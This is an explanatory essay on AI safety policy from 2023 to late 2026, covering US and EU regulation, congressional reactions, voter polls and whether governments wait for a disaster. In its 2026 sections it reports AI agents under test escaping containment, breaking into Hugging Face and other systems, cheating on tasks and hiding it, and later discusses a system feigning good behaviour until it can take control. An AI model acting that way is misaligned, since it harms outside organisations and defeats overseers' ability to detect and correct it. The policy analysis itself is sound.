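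On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. At the next major summit, in Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, which said little about catastrophic risk. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name.

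The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk rules had been due on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

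The same law made the act stricter in one respect. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent, as Slovenia's regulator AKOS explains. The duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) found that AI's share of debate in 33 parliaments rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026, so fading attention does not explain the retreat. The subject did shift toward work, whose share of AI debate rose from 18% to 34%. The retreat more closely resembles what happened to American climate policy. In both cases, companies had a great deal of money at stake, and a new president could undo an order without passing a law. Competition with China gave opponents of AI rules another argument, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model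 close to the best American ones in January 2025. As with carbon emissions, each country could benefit from other countries' restraint without restraining itself, and a government that restrained its own developers might also lose military and economic ground.

### What still passed

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, which left states free to act. Support for regulation was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Many of the ban's opponents wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on imitating singers' voices, rather than rules about catastrophic risk.

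California did so that September, when Newsom signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. These are the kind of process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. The law does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Wiener had given up the most expensive parts of his first bill, and the AI company Anthropic endorsed the second.

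New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the act closer to California's law, although it requires incident reports within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Also in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

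### Four dates for frontier AI

The table covers warnings that highly capable AI could escape control or help people cause mass harm. Some places regulated other harms earlier. New York City, for instance, passed a law on bias in automated hiring tools in 2021.

| Date | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | May 1960 (Wiener); 2014 for a full argument (Bostrom) | The same |
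| Official acknowledgement | November 2023, Bletchley declaration | The same |
| Serious agenda attention | June 2023, Parliament's amendments to the AI Act | May 2023, first Senate oversight hearing |
| First binding rule | June 2024, AI Act | October 2023, reporting order, revoked January 2025; September 2025, California law |

The EU adopted a rule 64 years after Wiener's warning and ten years after Bostrom's. The longer figure mostly reflects how long the technology took to arrive. Ten years is fast compared with the response to asbestos or climate change, but those warnings had proved right. If the fears about frontier AI turn out to be exaggerated, the speed will look less impressive.

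## AI risk in 2026: incidents, insiders' warnings and the government response

By the start of 2026 the US government had been retreating from AI safety rules for a year, and the harms behind the most serious warnings were still hypothetical. That summer, AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers, and people who built such systems then warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone. Researchers usually wait until long after events to test theories of how institutions come to pay attention to risks, when they already know which warnings led to laws. In 2026, however, several people recorded their expectations in advance.

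### Spring and summer

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but was unsure how much better it was at finding them.

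*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reported in June that President Trump had just signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI. Governor Newsom had signed one in May to prepare California's workers for disruption. At the Dublin conference Bracy was covering, a panel discussed which "shock event" might bring more regulation. Its chair, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest event was not always the one that led to rules, and that timing, public pressure, news coverage and the way shocks combine all mattered. The panel focused on cyberattacks using AI, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure such as banks.

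In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their contained environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Hugging Face's chief executive called the intrusion "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also escaped tests and gained access to other organisations' systems.

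The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge is the usual remedy for pluralistic ignorance, and staff who had worried privately could now see how many colleagues agreed.

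Congress did very little. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described a Senate in recess until 14 September and a House whose leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign. Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Lori Trahan, had asked for hearings on the Hugging Face intrusion. Twenty representatives had written to Speaker Mike Johnson to ask for open hearings, but Irwin could find no committee planning one. Members were also occupied with a budget bill, a war with Iran and several ethics scandals. Sanders and Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Irwin predicted that neither it nor the other new bills would advance.

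Like other focusing events, the intrusion was sudden and rare, but ordinary people saw no damage. Observers disputed how close it had come to disaster, as they did after Three Mile Island. Irwin quotes Ajeya Cotra, an outside researcher who investigated the intrusion for the evaluation group METR, as saying she felt it was more than halfway to an AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax".

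### Five days in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on the social network X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the decade was out. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

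By Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders.

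Solender's report on the select committee also shows how limited attention works. Some members disliked the idea of a new panel because it might intrude on their own committees' territory. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong but supported the panel, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI when another committee could do it.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to improve its best models more slowly. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, but this time company leaders accepted that development should slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that safety concerns would delay the company's initial public offering.

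David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, replied that companies worried about the pace could slow down without involving Washington. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) adds that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley saw the warnings as a ploy by the largest developers to get rules that suited them.

Sacks's reply fails if the danger comes from whichever company is furthest ahead, because a company that slows down alone then loses business without reducing the danger. It would be a good reply if a company made itself safer by slowing down. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot, but it does not settle whether the rules would be good. DuPont also expected to do better than its smaller rivals under limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer.

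### The refusal

Trump dismissed the warnings on 13 September as the work of "negative forces", and the next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Johnson was more measured, telling NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not understand. On 15 September he told reporters that the companies could "self-police" and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

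Trump's response was literal denial in Cohen's sense, which does not make it wrong. Johnson thought the fears were overstated, but he mainly argued that responding to them was somebody else's job. He also argued for deliberately waiting for a solution and proposed a summit with the companies to look for one, but he set no date for a decision.

The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz, but he wasn't sure it would make any progress. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks. Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm, and several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

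Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged a day later that the window for acting before the elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a company-controlled "kill switch" for shutting down AI systems. He thought passing any other AI bill would be impossible before the elections, and probably also in the short session between the elections and January.

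These were the main proposals with named sponsors in mid-September.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
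| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Require public safety plans from large developers, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Thune (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them |

The last three bills consist mostly of the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. The situation fits Kingdon's account, in that officials had accepted that there was a problem and specialists had proposals ready, but the President, who could veto any bill, opposed them all. The proposals were less ready than the acid rain plan of 1990 because supporters of regulation had not agreed on a single one. The Obernolte–Trahan bill lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because it would override state laws. Disagreement over overriding state laws had also held up the oil spill bill.

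At the White House summit on 29 September, the companies' leaders accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments and tighter internal controls, instead of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The agreement set no consequences for a company that broke it, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). When the Clinton administration left online privacy to companies, it at least promised to reconsider if they failed to protect it.

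### What voters wanted and what they voted on

Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, as distinct from their opinion of it. Polls from the autumn of 2026 measured both.

| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Are guardrails for AI important? | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Very or somewhat important 91% |
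| Should government regulate AI more strictly? | Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October | Yes: Democrats 80%, Republicans 61% |
| How fast is AI developing? | AP-NORC, published 8 October | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Is it among the most important issues for your vote? | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Economy 85%, health care 69%, Iran war 64%, AI 35% |
| Is it extremely important to your vote? | Gallup, 1–19 October | Iran 47%, data-centre construction 30% |

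Support for regulation was broad. Even when asked to choose, 73% of people in the first Reuters/Ipsos poll said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% said the reverse (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). In the second poll, 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

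But most voters cared more about other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the AP-NORC and Gallup rankings, and Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) confirms that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's poll. The percentages depend on the question asked. Khatib's *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (2026) reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", far below AP-NORC's 85%. The order of the issues is more reliable, and AI ranked far down the list.

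Even the 35% overstates how many people were voting on catastrophic risk, since people also worried about AI's effect on jobs and electricity bills. In the second Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% worried that it might escape control and endanger humanity. Gallup's question was about data centres, which many candidates of both parties were campaigning against. None of these polls measured how many people would change their vote over the risk of extinction.

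A legislator who ignored the issue therefore had little to fear. Few people thought either party was better at handling AI, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), so taking up the issue offered no obvious electoral reward either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent voice on AI risk, said AI was not most Americans' chief concern and should not be.

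The September warnings also seem to have changed officials' behaviour more than they changed public opinion. Lange reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%, in a poll with a three-point margin of error. People were already worried, but more politicians talked about the risks in September.

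### After the elections

Democrats won the elections on 3 November, and Senators Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen are competing to be majority leader. Sanders told CNN that AI had been a major campaign issue across the country, and data centres, at least, were a major issue.

Oz Amram runs a website that tracks what members of Congress say about AI. In a count published on 19 November, he found that 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously (Amram, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, 2026). Claude, an AI model, did the first grading. Amram then checked almost every senator but fewer of the House members, so the House figure is less certain.

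Those numbers are high for a subject that had struggled to get a hearing in August, but far too low to pass a law over the President's objection. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House if everyone votes. Amram's count is 25 senators and 170 representatives short of a veto override, and some of the people he counted would not vote for a binding rule, since lawmakers can take a risk seriously and still prefer that companies deal with it.

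On the day of Amram's count, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI safety caucus. Public and official interest in AI had therefore survived the elections, although Downs's issue-attention cycle would lead us to expect it to fade.

In December Congress had many AI bills in committee, on subjects from copyright to kill switches (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026), but it had passed no law regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, identified three major proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Another proposal, still a discussion draft,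 would put government evaluators inside the companies. The third, Trahan's bill, was a revised version of the one she had sponsored with Obernolte. Its sponsors had dropped the provision that lost the September version much of its support, but the change may make it harder to win over Republicans and companies that want one national rule.

Amram thinks some action by Congress is achievable in 2027, especially after another incident or another warning as prominent as Coxon's. Basu thinks consensus on federal regulation is almost unimaginable until early 2029, when Trump's term ends. Both wrote before the new Congress met, so their forecasts will be a fairer test of the theories than any explanation written afterwards.

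### States and the European Union

The rules that applied to frontier AI in 2026 came from laws passed before the summer's incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January, so it already bound the largest developers when the Hugging Face intrusion happened. In September, LaCasse noted in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the states were still moving ahead with their own rules.

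In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models also already applied. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers who broke them from August 2026. The delay to the high-risk rules took effect in the same month as the intrusion, but the Commission had proposed the delay the previous November, so it was not a response to the intrusion.

Rules for frontier AI took effect in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. The American federal government has none. State legislators and the EU were ahead of Congress because they had acted before the alarm of September, not because they reacted to it faster. They passed their laws with less attention and no disaster, and those laws were already in place when the incidents came.

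### Why a resignation moved Congress

Congress barely reacted when AI agents broke into a company's systems in July, but dozens of members demanded action within three days of one researcher's resignation in September. Three explanations for the difference are plausible, and the events of 2026 allow a rough test of each.

Coxon may have been a more convincing messenger than an incident report. He knew the industry from inside and gave up money to speak, and a resignation is a simpler story than a security failure. LaCasse cites reporting by the news site Semafor, whose sources said that Coxon's departure was a large part of the motive for the Senate talks between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz. The 1,171 people who signed the July statement included far more senior insiders, but they kept their jobs and had little visible effect on Congress. Coxon's plain language may have mattered as much as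 his sacrifice, since he said that people might die, while the signatories wrote cautiously about an "option to buy time".

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence in its approach to safety. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. A Senate subcommittee heard from other former insiders that September, but the reaction was much weaker than in 2026. This suggests that a resignation, even at great personal cost, is not enough by itself to get a strong response from Congress.

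The weakest of the three explanations is that the timing was better in September than in July or August, when members were leaving Washington or already away. When Coxon posted his warning, the Senate was in recess for another six days, and the House had one week of sessions left before the elections. On 4 September, Irwin had given those same facts as reasons to expect silence. Politicians made statements anyway, but Congress's absence made it harder to pass a law, and the bills went nowhere, as she had predicted.

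The remaining possibility is that the warnings accumulated. By 8 September Congress had heard about Mythos, the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's similar incidents. On 4 September Reuters had revealed that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May. The company had known about this for weeks without telling the public. Martin gives a cumulative effect as one reason the subject broke through, along with the Hugging Face intrusion and reports that people had tried to use AI for research that could help make biological weapons. Coxon's resignation could have been the last small addition to a long backlog, as in the worked example of the overloaded committee.

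Lawmakers' written statements support this. Solender (2026) reported on 15 September, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that Hawley and Blumenthal had asked for a vote on their bill. Their letter said that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. The House caucus on AI safety said it formed because of the July breach and Anthropic's disclosures, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. This evidence is not conclusive, because politicians writing for the record would rather cite an actual break-in than a stranger's prediction. Hawley and Blumenthal also wrote their letter a week after the resignation and about two months after the intrusion they cited, so the resignation may have prompted it.

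The intrusion was probably the main reason for the government response, and the resignation probably triggered it. This fits what MacDougall said in June about shocks combining, although the panel had not discussed a resignation. It also fits the research on media storms and the finding that coverage affects speeches and hearings more than laws.

Amodei's essay makes it harder to judge how much Coxon achieved. Martin regards the essay, not the resignation, as the most immediate cause of the public debate. The essay cannot explain the calls for action that Solender reported on 11 September, because Amodei had not yet published it, but it could explain much of what came after. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said Amodei's warning convinced him that AI development must slow down.

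This case alone is not enough to separate these explanations, because the incidents, the resignation and the companies' change of position all came within about ten weeks. A resignation in a year without incidents, or another serious intrusion that no insider publicised, would be better evidence.

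## Does AI need a disaster before governments act?

The AI incidents of 2026 did little visible damage, and Congress passed no law in response. Some prominent people in the field think governments will act only after something far worse. Geoffrey Hinton thinks an AI disaster like Chernobyl is only a matter of time (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*). In July the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the head of a leading AI company expected governments to take no effective action before a disaster on that scale. The executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe (Gardels, *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*).

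### Warning shots and risk awareness moments

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future risk plain to decision-makers, but writers disagree about how much harm an event must do to count as one. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a definition under which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe, and uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern.

The public and officials learn about Birkland's focusing events at the same time, but a warning shot can be private, as when a company tells a government that a model tried to escape during testing. A focusing event also doesn't have to be a sign of a larger danger. The Exxon Valdez spill, for example, was mainly a sign that more oil spills could happen.

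AI policy researchers also use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point when enough decision-makers fear an extreme risk to make drastic measures possible, though not certain. A book or a scientific argument can bring one about without anyone being hurt. In October 1939, President Roosevelt received a letter signed by Albert Einstein, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. No such bomb existed, but Roosevelt set up a committee within days. His government went on to build the bomb, so recognizing a risk does not always lead to restraint.

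The claim that warning shots lead to action is close to true by definition. A warning shot is an event that makes a risk plain to officials, so an event they dismiss does not count as one. To test the claim, researchers would have to decide beforehand which events count.

### The argument for expecting a disaster first

The executive's pessimism rests on an argument with three premises.

1. Restraining the most capable AI would be very costly, and a company or country that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals.
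2. Governments accept such costs only when the danger feels urgent to voters or to officials themselves.
3. Forecasts, expert warnings and near misses do not create enough urgency, but deaths and destruction do.

It follows that governments will not restrain AI until it has caused a disaster.

The premise about cost is the best supported. Russell said that a chief executive who held back a new system until it was safe would lose the job, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said they would stop only if everyone else did. The premise about urgency fits the history of carbon limits. The claim that only destruction creates urgency is too strong, since governments agreed to limit CFCs without a visible catastrophe, although cheap substitutes were expected. Destruction is also not always enough, since the international response to Fukushima was modest.

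The argument is reassuring only if people survive the disaster with time to act, blame AI for it, and respond with restraint.

### A disaster that comes too late

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks AI is on course to cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they accept that an emergency could prompt a serious effort to halt AI development, "but only if humanity survives" it.

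A small disaster might not come first, because a system capable of long-term planning might behave well until it was strong enough to take control. But less capable systems may try to do so and fail, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were caught even though they had concealed what they were doing. This is only modest evidence that clumsy attempts come before competent ones, because nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed.

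A disaster may also come too late. Russell distinguishes the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier one, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. Most of the people he talks to think the earlier moment has passed. If the research needs ten more years and only five remain, research prompted by a disaster tomorrow would finish five years too late, so the disaster would also have to stop development.

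### Incidents that people get used to

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. People shared the conversations as jokes, and Microsoft limited how long users could talk to the chatbot. This was a reasonable fix, but only for one product. Barnett and Scher warn against responding to an emergency with "shallow, local patches".

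People can read a near miss as proof that the danger is real or as proof that the safeguards work. NASA's managers came to read O-ring damage as proof that the safeguards worked, and each safe landing made that reading easier.

Even after an enormous disaster, the cause may remain uncertain. The COVID-19 pandemic may have begun with a laboratory accident, but nobody has proved it. According to AI Impacts, by the end of 2023 there had been some efforts to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, but no significant change in policy. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, President Trump ordered limits on American funding for such research. If an AI agent caused a long power cut, engineers might spend weeks suspecting a software fault or a foreign attack, and the public might lose interest before the cause was known.

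Some harmless events, by contrast, seem to have had large effects. Scientists in Scotland announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Cloning had little to do with genetically modified food, yet AI Impacts lists Dolly's cloning among the events that contributed to a sharp rise in European opposition to such food between 1996 and 1999. Mad cow disease is on the same list, and the two events were so close together that their effects are hard to separate. AI Impacts also says it checked some of its cases less thoroughly than others. But if the account is even roughly right, people's existing fears mattered more than the amount of harm the event did.

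### When a shock speeds up a race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch frightened the United States into going faster, and within a year it had founded NASA and greatly increased federal spending on science education. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had similarly frightened the Soviet Union into accelerating its bomb project and Britain into restarting its own, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

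A model by David Tan of Macquarie University explains how this could happen with AI. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two rivals, each able to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Let *V* be the value of the technology, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

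- for the side that deploys first, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the side that comes second, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe does equal damage, *D*, to both sides, so *D* cancels out when one payoff is subtracted from the other. The advantage of going first is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*.

Suppose the technology is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing.

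| Situation | Deploy first | Come second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe costs each side 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| Catastrophe costs each side 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| Cost is 500, and each side thinks the rival's system is only 60% safe | −30 | −200 | 170 |
| Cost is 1,000, and each side thinks the rival's system is only 60% safe | −130 | −400 | 270 |

In every row a rational player deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of values of *V* where this happens the "suicide region". In the first row it runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and doubling the loss from a catastrophe extends it to 262.5. A warning shot that convinced both sides that a catastrophe would be twice as bad would leave the incentive to race unchanged. If each side also trusted its own safety work more than its rival's, the warning would strengthen that incentive.

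The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. If both sides held back, each would get zero, which is better than −30. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already started. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation, which covers the choice before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Under those conditions, a frightening event could help by giving each side reason to believe that the other wants to stop.

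Tan also assumes that a warning shot shows how bad a catastrophe would be, but it might instead show that one is more likely. A higher likelihood would reduce the advantage of going first, but in this example the advantage disappears only when the chance of safety falls to 10%. The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the side that came second received about 48% of the value, both would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

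Tan thinks a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, either by sharing the winner's gains or by making developers post a large deposit that they would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. The full deposit would be twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which he concedes nobody could pay, though a smaller one would still discourage haste. His model is theoretical, with no data behind it, but it shows that fear alone need not slow anyone down.

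### Is AI more like pollution or more like war?

Some campaigners for a halt to AI development think governments don't need a disaster before they act. They argue that officials could delay action on asbestos or oil spills because the victims were other people. An AI system that nobody could control would also threaten presidents, generals and company directors. Once these leaders understood the danger, they would treat it like a possible war, which governments spend heavily to prepare for before anyone attacks. These campaigners therefore consider nuclear weapons a better comparison than pollution.

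| | Pollution | Nuclear weapons, 1945–46 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Mostly people with little power | Everyone, including leaders | Everyone, if the worst warnings are right |
| Who controls the technology | Many companies | Governments | A few companies at the frontier, many others behind them |
| Evidence of danger | Slow and statistical | Two destroyed cities | Incidents, tests and theory |
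| Checking on rivals | Often possible | Fairly easy, since tests and plants are hard to hide | Hard, since the same chips have ordinary uses |
| Value of getting ahead | Lower costs | Levels off once a country can retaliate | No obvious limit |

Zaidi and Dafoe note most of these differences between nuclear weapons and AI, and nearly all of them make AI harder to control. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison. Critics object that AI is a general technology with uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. Hatz answers that even a poor match can be useful by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

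Personal danger is also a less reliable motive than this argument requires. President Trump was hospitalized with COVID-19 in 2020, yet his second administration left the White House office for pandemic policy with almost no staff. Leaders must believe a danger is real before it can motivate them, and in September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### Did nuclear control succeed?

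The physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of an arms race to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. He wanted the Allies to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. In September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr watched.

Governments took international control of nuclear technology seriously only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. By December Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international body that would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and relied on openness more than punishment.

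Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, added penalties that no country could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons.

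The negotiations had failed by the end of the year. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* concludes that the arms race followed. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved its commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted.

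Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The Soviet Union also saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Hatz describes research suggesting that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only because each superpower could by then destroy the other.

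This history partly supports the campaigners. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had formally offered to give it up, a proposal that would normally have seemed naive. But Bohr's warning had failed before the bombing, when the danger was still theoretical, and it seems very unlikely that the offer would have come without two destroyed cities and a world war. Fear of a shared danger put radical proposals on the agenda, but it could not make rivals trust each other.

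### Preparing in advance

Plans drawn up beforehand are useful whether or not governments need a disaster before they act. After Chernobyl, governments could adopt treaties within five months because experts had already written the guidelines. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, before anyone decides to use it. That would include knowing where the large stocks of AI chips are and having a plan for shutting down a system that has escaped. They ask whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it.

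A more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets out a treaty that governments could adopt in stages. By its own account, the treaty would give up some of AI's benefits, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Opponents can reasonably add that governments tend to use powers they acquire. Barnett and Scher suggest several levels of intervention, partly because a false alarm would be expensive.

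The detailed plan of 1946 shows that preparation has limits. Rivals may see a proposal written in one country as a way of keeping them behind, so they need to help draft it. Tan expects inspections to calm a race while both sides are far from the finish, but a country that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

Hoping for a warning shot is harder to defend than preparing for one. It means hoping that people will die so that others become easier to persuade, and it assumes that the public cannot understand a danger until a disaster happens. It can also make campaigners careless about smaller harms they could help prevent. Some people reply that engineers learn from real failures such as plane crashes, which is a good reason to investigate every incident thoroughly but doesn't justify hoping for one.

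The executive Russell described was choosing between two bad outcomes, and expecting a disaster is different from hoping for one. But he runs one of the few companies that could support binding rules before either outcome happens.
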